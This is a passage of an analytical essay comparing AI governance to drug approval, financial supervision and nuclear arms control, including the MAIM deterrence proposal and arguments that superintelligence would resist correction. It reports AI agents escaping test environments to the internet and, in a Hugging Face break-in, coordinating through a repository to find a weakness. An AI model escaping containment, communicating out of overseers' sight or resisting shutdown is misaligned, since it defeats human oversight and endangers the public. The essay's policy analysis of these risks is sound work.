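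Supervision can be as strict as approval before release. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on which duties companies should have, but the possibilities they describe range from publishing information about risky activities to the licences and continuous inspections required of a nuclear plant. According to GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, bank supervisors can read internal documents, interview employees, evaluate new products before they go to market and require changes. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* cites a suggestion that AI supervisors should also be able to prohibit, delay or undo a deployment. An agency with those powers could do most of what Tegmark wants from an FDA for AI, without waiting for a company to submit an application.

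The drawback of requiring approval is that it gives officials a great deal of discretion. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* would accept such discretion only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, and where the aim matters more than the risks. Those risks appear in Ball's complaint that in June 2026 officials with little experience of frontier AI were deciding which models the public could use, and that no company could find out what would satisfy them.

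Supervising only the biggest spenders also leaves out smaller developers, who may be dangerous if models some way behind the frontier become good enough to help build bioweapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this, although they would invest heavily in making infrastructure more resilient.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a mixture of the two approaches in July 2026. He based it on Finra, the industry-funded organisation that polices Wall Street under government oversight, but his version would test individual AI models. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its maker could deploy it in the United States.

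### When the victim is not the buyer

People who take a dangerous medicine or fly on a dangerous plane bear most of the harm, so customers have their own reason to avoid careless makers. The comparison with medicines also works well for some AI products, such as a chatbot that harms its own user by encouraging a child's suicidal thoughts.

Competition for customers does less to prevent a pandemic than to prevent harm to the customers themselves. The victims of a pandemic may never have used the model that helped to cause it, and the terrorist who did use it got what he wanted. Other customers gain very little individually from the safeguards that would have stopped him, and may find them a nuisance, so competing companies will provide too little of this kind of safety. The argument for a public rule is therefore stronger for AI than for an ordinary consumer product.

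But the regulator cannot copy the medical method unchanged. The benefits and harms of a cancer drug fall on the same group of people, and a patient may reasonably accept severe side effects for a chance of a cure. With AI, the regulator would have to weigh the benefits to users against possible deaths among people who gained nothing and never agreed to the risk. A warning label would not help those people, because they don't decide whether to use the product. A trial could not measure the danger directly either, because nobody can start even a small pandemic to see how far it spreads.

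Ball mentioned a biological product that raises the same problem, though he was making a different point. A company sells an engineered bacterium that is supposed to prevent tooth decay, and he said that users will pass it to everyone they kiss. According to Ball, it needs no FDA approval because the statute classes it as a probiotic. If he is right about the law, a rule based on product type does not cover a risk to people who never bought the product.

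Ball's proposed private certification scheme would also affect third parties. *Liability for misuse of models* quotes its central bargain, in which developers who opt in receive protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. The people who lose the chance to sue would often be third parties, who had no part in the bargain. They would be better off only if certification prevented more harm than the threat of a lawsuit would have.

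### When the harm comes before the sale

Product approval determines whether a product can go on sale, but an AI model can do damage before then, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous traits such as deception to appear during training, when developers will find them hardest to detect. A company might also never sell its most powerful model, since it could use the model internally to trade on financial markets or to design the next one.

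In 2023 Tegmark asked for safety and security checks before training, a licence before deployment and monitoring for as long as the system is in use. In the debate he added the precedent of gain-of-function research, experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. Controls on this research apply to the experiment, because the laboratory is not selling the pathogen. Researchers need a facility with the right biosafety level, from one to four, and some need permission in advance. Tegmark said that the US government had recently tightened these controls. He called the attempt to build AI systems that improve themselves "digital gain-of-function research" and asked why it should have no binding rules.

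This is a better precedent than the rules for sandwiches or pills for harm that starts in the laboratory. Ball answered that software is very hard to regulate, and returned to physical chokepoints such as DNA screening. But DNA screening would not stop an agent from breaking into another company's computers, which doesn't require a laboratory.

Tegmark's comparison also has a weakness, because AI developers know much less before they start than biologists do. Biologists can often choose the right containment for a pathogen from what they already know about it, although an experiment that alters it may surprise them. AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only by training it.

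One response is to keep checking during training. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would have federal agencies define hazard levels for AI, modeled partly on biosafety levels, and would place independent examiners inside the companies. *Certified Safe* would have developers forecast a model's abilities before training and recommends new estimates at checkpoints. A large gap between forecast and result would suggest to the regulator that the developer did not understand what it was building.

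A rule that applies before sale is also harder to enforce for AI than for medicines. A drug company earns nothing from a medicine that it keeps in the laboratory, so it eventually has to apply for approval. But an AI company can profit from a model that no outsider knows about, and *Certified Safe* lists covert internal use among its main enforcement problems. A regulator would therefore need a way to detect training as it happens. Tegmark's 2023 statement proposed that companies register large training runs and any purchase or lease of large amounts of computing hardware.

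## The case for treating AI like nuclear weapons

An American regulator could register every large training run in the United States and still have no authority over one in China. Governments faced the same problem with nuclear weapons, where each had to restrain rivals it could not regulate. Chakravorti (2026), writing in Foreign Policy, compares AI to nuclear weapons for this sort of reason, and thinks people are too quick to compare it to electrification.

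*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, develops the position furthest. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang then headed Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. They consider comparisons with electricity and software a useful start, but think these leave out the danger to national security.

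### Four claims in one comparison

People who liken AI to nuclear weapons may be making any of four claims. The first is about how bad the worst outcome could be. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposes no remedy, and because it also lists pandemics, signing it did not commit anyone to the view that AI works like a weapon. Elon Musk went further and rated the risk from AI significantly higher than the risk from nuclear weapons (Klyman and Piliero, *AI and the A-bomb*, 2024).

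Some also compare the AI race to the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", according to Gibbons.

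People who make the claim about inspection usually call for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to bombs. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both proposed similar bodies. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) describes an interview in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he might end up like Robert Oppenheimer, whose work on the bomb later haunted him. Hassabis answered by recommending an international institution, with the IAEA as a guide.

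The last claim is that rival states can restrain each other by threats, as the nuclear powers did. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang build their strategy around this claim, which conflicts with the proposal for a race. They expect that a superintelligence project in the American desert would be visible to satellites, open to attack and dependent on researchers, a large fraction of them Chinese nationals. They also expect that China would not wait for it to succeed. They conclude from nuclear history that trying to build superintelligence first would invite an attack, whereas supporters of a race draw on the same history to argue that the United States should do so.

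### What 43 studies took from the nuclear record

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, has reviewed how scholars use the comparison. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web, and followed up reference lists, for English-language work that was mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on nuclear history, theory or institutions. She excluded works that mentioned the comparison without engaging properly with a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or dealt only with how existing law applies to particular military uses of AI. She sorted the remaining 43 works into four problem areas.

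One study of the early development of a powerful technology, by Toby Ord, found that Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy. He therefore rejects plans to put off AI safety work until just before someone builds a very powerful system, because rivals would be close behind and the leader would have little time to spare.

Scholars of international security and strategy tend to agree that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, since AI is not a specific weapon. In a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines features of arms races and patent races, investment in safety can increase risk by encouraging competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

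The third area is international institutions. The IAEA is the most popular model, though most of the analyses also stress its limits. The fourth area is domestic safety regulation, much of it for nuclear reactors. Some of these works propose requiring developers to show that certain risks stay below a set threshold, which is close to what Tegmark wants from an FDA for AI. So a person can borrow from nuclear regulation without thinking of AI as a weapon.

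Hatz's main finding is that most of this borrowing does not require the two technologies to be closely alike. Nuclear theory supplies a vocabulary for describing rivalry, failed policies serve as warnings, and the bold proposals of the 1940s, such as the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, make bold ideas about AI easier to discuss. This answers critics who think that listing the differences is enough to reject the comparison. But her method favoured works whose authors already expected to learn something from nuclear history, so it could hardly have shown that the comparison was useless. And a precedent like the Baruch Plan, which failed, can make a proposal respectable without making it more likely to work.

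### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The case for deterrence depends on AI resembling nuclear weapons more closely, because it is a prediction about how states will behave. Hendrycks and colleagues call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

If the United States began a crash programme to build superintelligence, the decisive stage would be what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems take over AI research completely and design their own successors. In their example, someone builds an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person and makes 10,000 copies of it. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, they would complete a decade of development in a year.

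China would then face two bad outcomes. If the Americans kept control of the result, they might gain weapons and wealth that left China at their mercy. If they lost control, everyone, including China, would be in danger. China would therefore threaten to wreck the programme before it was complete. It could begin with covert operations that spoil training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally destroy equipment or buildings. To act in time, it would have to know that the programme existed, what it was for and roughly how far it had got. It would also have to tell Washington in advance which activities would provoke a response.

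China has reason to sabotage an American superintelligence programme if p × L > E, where p is its estimate of the chance that the programme ends in American dominance or a loss of control, L is what China would lose in that case, and E is the expected harm to China from carrying out the sabotage, including any retaliation. If China put p at 5%, sabotage would make sense whenever E was less than a twentieth of L. Since L might be the survival of the state, China could accept very severe harm. If Washington believes all this, it expects to spend a fortune on a programme that will never work, so it does not start one. The United States makes the same threat against Chinese projects, and neither side attempts a monopoly.

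Hendrycks and colleagues think this partly describes the present, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage and the great powers already face that threat, with or without an agreement. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend that states publish escalation ladders, which are lists of responses ordered from mild to severe, so that a covert attack on a training run is not mistaken for the start of a war. They also recommend that states put data centres far from cities, to reduce deaths from a physical strike, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them to avoid false alarms.

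### MAIM and nuclear deterrence, condition by condition

The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) gives the standard account of mutual assured destruction. If each side has nuclear weapons that can survive the other's first strike, near-certain retaliation deters both from attacking. This requires each side to recognise an attack, retain the means to respond, and know which actions would provoke retaliation.

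A large nuclear attack would be hard to miss. It is much harder to recognise when a research programme has reached the stage that MAIM forbids. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the United States discovered the first Soviet bomb test by using aircraft with special paper filters to collect radioactive particles over the following days and weeks, and even then some senior officials refused to believe it. Nothing comparable will mark the arrival of superintelligence, which people may recognise only gradually.

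Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that a huge data centre shows up on satellite images, but the images would not show whether its chips were being used to serve customers or to design the next model. Even METR, working inside Anthropic with the company's cooperation, could only roughly estimate how much Anthropic's AI progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would usually have less access, so its estimate of p could be badly wrong. The threat would never be carried out if the estimate was too low, and China might attack an ordinary commercial project if it was too high.

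Superintelligence also differs from nuclear weapons in when a country can respond. After a nuclear attack, a country can still retaliate from submarines that the attacker failed to find. If it waits until a rival has superintelligence, it may be unable to respond, because the new system might be able to defend its own computers or locate those submarines. It therefore has to strike first, based on a forecast.

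Nuclear deterrence and MAIM also have opposite security requirements. In nuclear deterrence, each side makes its weapons as hard to destroy as it can, which helps keep the peace, whereas MAIM requires rivals' projects to stay vulnerable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that security must therefore fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep models away from terrorists but weak enough for other states to watch and sabotage the work. Hendrycks and colleagues' plan to keep dangerous models from terrorists includes much better protection against theft, which would also shut out some of the spies and saboteurs on whom deterrence depends.

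They have a partial reply, which is that a missile does not need a flaw in the software. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is otherwise fairly favourable to deterrence and predicts that it will slow both sides down. But it warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and a state might have to risk nuclear war to stop a training run. In the inequality, better computer security raises E until the threat is no longer believable or carrying it out would be a catastrophe in itself.

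On paper, the red line is the condition MAIM comes closest to meeting. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that rivals should be able to monitor the line and should communicate it clearly, and that it should relate to the activity they want to prevent. Its example is training a model with some advanced level of hacking ability. Hendrycks and colleagues draw another possible line between fully autonomous AI research and research in which AI merely assists. In practice, a company could cross that line gradually. Research is not fully autonomous if ten people approve the system's plans each morning, and the same may be true if one person approves them once a month. A state that waited until humans no longer approved any plans would probably act too late.

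### An older parallel: attacking a weapons programme

MAIM punishes the attempt to acquire a capability, so it seems closer to the preventive attacks that states have made, or considered, on each other's nuclear programmes than to mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves note that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

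A 2026 Foreign Affairs essay on the trouble with the nuclear comparison (republished in Russian by the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika) points out that Israeli air strikes destroyed nuclear programmes in Iraq and Syria. But India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan all built the bomb, because they were determined to and could withstand the pressure. The United States and China can withstand more pressure than any of those four, and each can answer an attack with nuclear weapons. The record therefore gives little reason to expect that either could safely stop the other by force, though fear of an attack might still make them more cautious.

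*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that most historical sabotage took place in wartime, and that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation from present relations between the United States and China. It also questions whether a state could keep up sabotage for many years, since a damaged training run can be restarted and the victim learns from each attack how to prevent the next.

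Hendrycks and colleagues defend MAIM mainly by comparing it with the alternatives. They argue that leaving AI development unrestricted would help terrorists, and that a state seeking a monopoly would provoke the attack it hoped to avoid by getting there first. A voluntary moratorium, in their view, would fail because armies want the capabilities it would ban and neither side could verify that the other had stopped. They also class setting thresholds and monitoring rival projects as "wicked" problems, which states must keep managing because they cannot be solved permanently, and this is a fair answer to critics who demand certainty.

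The point about verification also counts against their own proposal. If China cannot tell whether the United States is keeping a promise to stop, it will have much the same difficulty telling whether the United States has crossed a red line. An intelligence service can act on weaker evidence than a treaty inspector needs, which gives MAIM some advantage. But acting on weaker evidence also means more mistaken attacks on another nuclear power.

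Nuclear theory does not settle whether states should use deterrence to threaten AI infrastructure or to protect it. Under MAIM, states threaten to attack rivals' data centres. Hatz describes a proposal by Baum and colleagues in which states instead threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacks essential AI infrastructure, so that rival AI powers can coexist.

### Weapon or general-purpose technology

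Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, reject the nuclear comparison more generally. They have three objections.

AI differs from nuclear weapons in three ways. First, it is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the bomb is by far the most important use of nuclear fission. Most uses of AI will be commercial, and many of the military ones will be tools for logistics or analysis. Second, AI has no input as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium, though advanced chips come closest. Third, even one crude nuclear bomb changes how other countries treat its owner, while the strategic value of AI is more like that of the combustion engine, where an old model brings little influence and each improvement adds some.

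Klyman and Piliero add that nuclear inspectors have something definite to look for, because a country can run a civilian reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade. No such step separates peaceful AI from harmful AI, since a system that helps chemists find drugs may also help someone make a nerve agent. Companies also dominate AI development. In 2023 they produced 51 notable machine-learning models, while governments produced two.

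These are good reasons not to treat today's AI as a weapon, but Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that they apply less well to superintelligence. They accept that a breakthrough might give its owner a lasting advantage, which would make AI's strategic value binary, but they regard superintelligence as an ambiguous and unproven idea. Hendrycks and colleagues have built their strategy around that breakthrough. Because Horowitz and Kahn are planning for the most likely case and Hendrycks and colleagues for the worst, they could agree about every existing model and still disagree about policy.

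Horowitz and Kahn also play down the danger of misuse, noting that AI is only one of several things that make weapons easier to build. More physics PhDs would have the same effect, and governments don't regulate degrees as they regulate weapons. The comparison works for a model with roughly a graduate student's knowledge. But a physicist takes years to train and may refuse to help, whereas anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model for free and strip out its safeguards, a step that Klyman and Piliero call easy and cheap.

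Critics of nuclear-style rules propose fairly demanding alternatives. Horowitz and Kahn favour bodies that set standards for technologies already in wide use, and name the FDA and the International Civil Aviation Organization among their models, which puts them closer to the second position than to the first. They object to an "IAEA for AI" partly because it would take effort away from more practical schemes. Klyman and Piliero would limit what states do with AI where it is impossible to limit who has it. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union kept their navies but promised to avoid sailing dangerously close to each other and to give notice of risky manoeuvres. A similar agreement for AI could require notice of large training runs or dangerous incidents.

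One lesson from nuclear weapons that does apply to AI is that rivals can benefit from sharing safety technology. The United States shared the technology for permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon, with the Soviet Union. It benefited because Soviet weapons became less likely to go off by mistake. A method for keeping AI systems under control would be worth sharing for the same reason. However, Hatz reports a study by Ding that found such cooperation harder for complex technologies, because explaining how they work exposes secrets.

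### How well did nuclear governance work?

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade. Only nine have them now, a success that makes the comparison with AI attractive. The Foreign Affairs essay attributes this success less to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors, which many people credit, than to other causes. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their early programmes under heavy American pressure, which combined security guarantees with threats to withdraw military support. Sweden and Switzerland found the bomb too expensive. Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies, and South Africa dismantled six finished warheads as apartheid ended.

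Several of these causes have no obvious counterpart in AI. Governments saved money by abandoning bomb programmes, but they would lose a source of income by abandoning AI. South Korea could rely on American protection instead of building a bomb, but that protection cannot replace the software that Korean firms use.

The essay also attributes much of the absence of nuclear war to luck. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officers planned an invasion without knowing how many Soviet nuclear weapons were on the island. A Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo. When an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, the fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear weapons. If deterrence came that near to failing when both sides understood the weapons and could recognise an attack, MAIM would presumably fail more often. However, the first failure of MAIM might destroy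 a data centre, which is less serious than the loss of a city that would follow the first failure of nuclear deterrence.

Public opinion is another difference. Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed everyone what the bomb did, but AI has had no comparable event, as Digi24's Romanian account, *Norocul se poate epuiza*, also stresses. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed that advanced models left their test environments and reached the internet without permission, but these incidents did no large-scale damage and most people never noticed them. The essay expresses doubt that such incidents can sustain political support for strict oversight, but argues that waiting for a disaster would be too dangerous. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) concludes that governing AI at home is both harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks.

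### Command, safety and the Manhattan Project

Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison is misdirecting AI policy, but she finds it useful on one point. She thinks one person has too much power in both cases. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can make a decision that eventually harms millions of people.

Nuclear weapons and AI differ in the limits on the person who controls them. Voters elect the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, whereas the heads of AI companies answer to investors. Gibbons therefore wants oversight that binds every developer. The government's withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable shows that the companies are somewhat less free than she suggests, but the government was not applying a general rule of the kind she wants.

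Her second comparison is about what the Pentagon calls "surety", which means keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control. Armies guard the weapons and locks prevent unauthorised use, whereas AI companies make money by getting their models to as many people as possible. Warheads also can't act on their own, as AI agents can. In the Hugging Face break-in, by her account, OpenAI's agents turned a company repository into a message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, formed teams, and found a weakness that let them reach the internet. Gibbons concludes that surety is much easier to achieve for nuclear weapons than for advanced AI. If she is right, AI developers can take a standard from nuclear practice but will need other methods to meet it.

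Gibbons's account of the Manhattan Project goes back to the August 1939 letter in which Einstein warned President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany could be building them. Leo Szilard had written the letter and wanted Einstein's more famous signature. Einstein later called signing it his biggest regret. Germany never came close to a bomb. The Americans could not have known that in 1939, and their fear was reasonable, but the programme it started continued after the reason for it was gone. A government that launched a crash programme for superintelligence because China might have one would take the same kind of risk, and would give China grounds for the same fear.

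The "Manhattan Project" label also misdescribes the work. Physicists at Los Alamos worked in isolation, under state control, on a device with one use. Hendrycks and colleagues say that several "AI Manhattan Projects" are already under way, but private companies pay for them and sell the results to the public as they go. A government could not easily turn these projects into a secret weapons programme without giving up much of the money and talent that make them fast.

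Some Manhattan Project scientists worried that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, set the acceptable probability at three in a million, and that the test went ahead only after calculations put the risk below that. They fear that governments in an AI race might accept a more than 10% chance of losing control, over 30,000 times Compton's limit. However, Compton's colleagues could calculate their risk from known physics, and nobody can yet do the same for AI.

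### Harm without an explosion

In *Today's AI Threat*, a 2024 article from Stanford's centre for international security, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argue that AI is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war. Nuclear winter is the cooling and failed harvests that might follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight. Its effects would spread slowly from one system to another, and nobody can predict them with confidence. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack see AI disrupting society in a similar way, through disinformation, polarisation and fake media that weaken a shared sense of what is true. They say all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the most dangerous behaviour of the nuclear arms race, and warn that equating AI with a sudden attack may bring that thinking back.

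Comparing AI to nuclear winter still implies a large danger, since a nuclear winter could kill more people than the explosions, but it changes what governments should watch for. The examples given are much milder than the comparison implies. A reader may accept that AI worsens polarisation without expecting anything on the scale of failed harvests.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also describes a slower route to catastrophe. Companies that let AI make more of their decisions outcompete those that do not, and armies face the same pressure. Each step saves time or money. Eventually people no longer understand the systems they depend on and cannot switch them off without ruining themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as a loss of control, although no one has seized power and no project has crossed a red line. MAIM offers no protection against it, because a rival has no particular target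 to sabotage and may be doing the same thing.

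## The case that no precedent fits

Nuclear deterrence depends on people deciding whether to fire the weapons. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Persuasion, 2026), Andrea Miotti, whose nonprofit ControlAI campaigns for such a ban, argues that the whole international security system rests on the assumption that people decide how weapons are used. He thinks superintelligence would make that assumption false because it would pursue its own objectives, whereas even the most lethal weapon is a tool. This argument is central to the fourth position, that no earlier technology is a safe guide.

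The best-known version of this case is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) chose to answer this book because it is the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book's central claim is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it.

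Laid out in steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A bomb or a drug has no aims, but a superintelligence would pursue goals.
2. Its makers would not understand it well enough to ensure that it had the goals they intended.
3. If its goals conflicted with theirs, it would anticipate their attempts to correct it or switch it off, and would try to defeat them.
4. It could copy and improve itself, so it would probably succeed.
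5. Nobody could undo the failure, so nobody could use its lessons to do better next time.

The conclusion needs all five steps, so modest doubts about each one add up. If each step has an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, the chance of disaster is 33%. Tegmark's figure of more than 90% would require about 98% confidence in every step. Ball's 0.01% could come from giving each step about a 16% chance, or from giving one of them almost no chance. Both figures therefore imply a lot of confidence about a kind of system that nobody has observed.

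### What the makers understand

In *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe two ways AI could be easier to handle than a nuclear power plant. People who knew exactly how to build an AI could choose a good deal about how it thinks, whereas nobody can choose the physics of a reactor. AI might also help align AI.

They don't expect much from either approach. They write that nobody is anywhere near understanding AI that well, and that nobody has a good way to tell whether a proposed alignment method works. They add that an AI would already have to be very capable and very well aligned before people could rely on its help.

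Some evidence from late 2026 supports them on this point. If Alpöge's claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis holds up, a model has contributed to extremely hard work of a kind that a program can check line by line. But models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and judging an alignment method is more like judging an evaluation than checking a proof. AI may still help a great deal with the parts of alignment research that people can check.

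Yudkowsky and Soares note that nuclear engineers can calculate roughly how powerful a bomb will be before they build it, and know what concentration of fissile material will start the chain reaction. AI developers have no such theory. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. His statement is good evidence that AI developers lack a method, since he had little to gain by admitting it. It is weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do, since no one has observed one.

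### Only one attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to landing a spacecraft on Mars. Adler, in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, writes that engineers can only approximate Martian conditions before the craft enters the planet's atmosphere. The Mars Polar Lander, which cost more than $100 million, seems to have crashed because of something its engineers had not anticipated. With superintelligence, people can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, and the methods then have to work on the first system that is strong enough. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would not get a second try if they failed, whereas NASA could send another lander.

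How worrying this is depends on the size of the jump. The jump from a test chamber on Earth to the air on Mars is large. If AI improves in small steps, though, engineers may learn a lot about a system by studying a slightly weaker one that can't quite escape. There would still be a first system that could win, and its makers might not recognise it, but they would have evidence from similar systems.

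### Worse than a hydrogen bomb

Tegmark compares worst cases when he claims that superintelligence is more dangerous than hydrogen bombs. He cited calculations in which a global nuclear war with Russia would kill about 99% of Americans, mostly through starvation, and leave about three million alive. He said that if people lost control of a superintelligence, there might be nobody left to recover. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that survivors of a nuclear war could rebuild.

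This compares how much harm each disaster would do, but not how likely each is. Governments keep many nuclear weapons ready to fire, whereas no superintelligence exists. Someone could agree with Tegmark about the worst case and still think nuclear war is more urgent.

The survivors are one of ten contrasts in the supplement. Several others concern what the technology can do. Nuclear weapons don't make plans, improve themselves or reproduce, and building one in a laboratory doesn't let anybody deploy 100,000 copies a week later. Three of the ten concern what people do and believe. Venture-funded companies are not increasing nuclear stockpiles tenfold every year. Physicists agree that nuclear weapons kill, while some AI experts say that humans will merge with the machines. And world leaders treat nuclear war as a real possibility they must avoid.

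Those last contrasts could disappear if governments and companies changed their behaviour. These contrasts explain why AI is harder to govern now, but they don't show that it is a different kind of thing. In 1945 the major powers did not yet treat nuclear war as unacceptable either.

### Iron, computers and chain reactions

Ball disputes that self-improvement sets AI apart. People use iron to make better iron, computers to make better computers and energy to get more energy. Every general-purpose technology has such loops, he told Tegmark, and they do speed up progress, but none has ever run away. Tegmark agreed about the loops but said humans had always been part of them and had kept the pace down. He compared a loop without humans to a nuclear explosion, in which nobody intervenes and one atomic event leads to two, then four, then eight. If machines thought a hundred times faster than people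 and could copy knowledge instantly, he said, a month might bring more progress than a thousand years.

The hundredfold speed alone does not get him there. It gives the machines a little over eight years of thinking in one month, so they would need another factor of about 120 from their numbers or their quality. Hendrycks and colleagues imagined the same speed and 10,000 copies, but counted on only a tenfold acceleration.

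The comparison with a bomb also leaves out power reactors, which run on a chain reaction too, and where nobody handles the individual atoms either. In a reactor running steadily, each fission causes one more on average, while in a bomb it causes more than one. AI research has a similar threshold. Suppose each new generation of models makes research s times as fast, but the generation after it takes d times as much research to build. The time between generations is then multiplied by d/s, so it shrinks only if s is greater than d.

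If the first generation takes 12 months, s is 2 and d is 1.5, the next takes 9 months and the one after that just under 7. In theory, an endless series of generations would fit into four years, though a shortage of chips or some physical limit would stop it first. If d is 3 instead, the generations take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows even with no humans involved. Ball's examples suggest that in earlier technologies the difficulty of finding improvements rose fast enough to prevent a runaway, but we can't infer d for AI from them.

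Tegmark's point is about s, and a simple calculation supports him. If AI instantly does a share a of the research and people do the rest at their usual speed, research becomes 1/(1 − a) times as fast. That is about 1.35 times as fast for a share of 26%, ten times for 90%, and a hundred times for 99%.

Anthropic found that its model Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026). Leading means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports two of Anthropic's caveats, that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

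The formula is a rough guide because supervision takes time and AI also helps with much of the work it does not lead. METR separately estimated a rough doubling, but its range went as low as 1.3 times, and more chips or staff could explain part of the increase. These figures therefore do not show that AI itself caused a sustained doubling. On that evidence, Ball's description of an ordinary feedback loop still fit in 2026.

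But Tegmark, too, should expect a modest speed-up while people still do or supervise most of the work. Under the formula, the largest gains come when AI takes over the last few per cent of the work, so slow progress before then is weak evidence of what happens afterwards. People's share is already shrinking. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Software checked all their actions, and about 50 of the most worrying cases a week went to a person.

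The formula is also incomplete, because it treats research as if it were all labour. Training a large model takes time and many chips, no matter who designs the run. If experiments take up a fifth of a project's time and AI cannot shorten them, then replacing every human researcher with AI that works instantly makes the project at most five times as fast. That would still be a huge change, but far short of a chain reaction.

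### Conquerors, mercenaries and ants

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some analogies with superintelligence apply "in narrow ways". People who share their fear use many analogies. Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* quotes Yudkowsky's remark that people who build a skyscraper on an ant heap are not trying to kill the ants. Tegmark speaks of a new robot species.

Others have collected dozens of historical cases. Cortés defeated the far more numerous Aztecs with a small force, partly by allying with some of their discontented subjects. The Ayyubid sultans of Egypt bought boys from distant peoples and trained them as a slave cavalry with no loyalty outside the court. When a sultan died during a war, the cavalry's officers took over the state. The Praetorian Guard, which Augustus created to protect Rome's emperors, later murdered one and auctioned his throne.

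The analogy with these cases depends on which of their features produced the outcome. The Spaniards had better weapons and useful allies, but they also wanted what the Aztecs had. Their victory supports the claim that a small party with large advantages can defeat a big one. It does not show that an AI would want to defeat us, because the Spaniards brought their desire for gold from home, while an AI gets any aims it has from training. Cortés also was not more intelligent than Moctezuma in the way that a superintelligence would be more intelligent than us.

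The comparison with species involves a difference in intelligence, but animals try to survive and reproduce because evolution eliminated those that did not, whereas developers select models that are useful to customers. A model might still resist being switched off, since it cannot finish its task if it isn't running. That is a serious argument, but the comparison with ants does not strengthen it.

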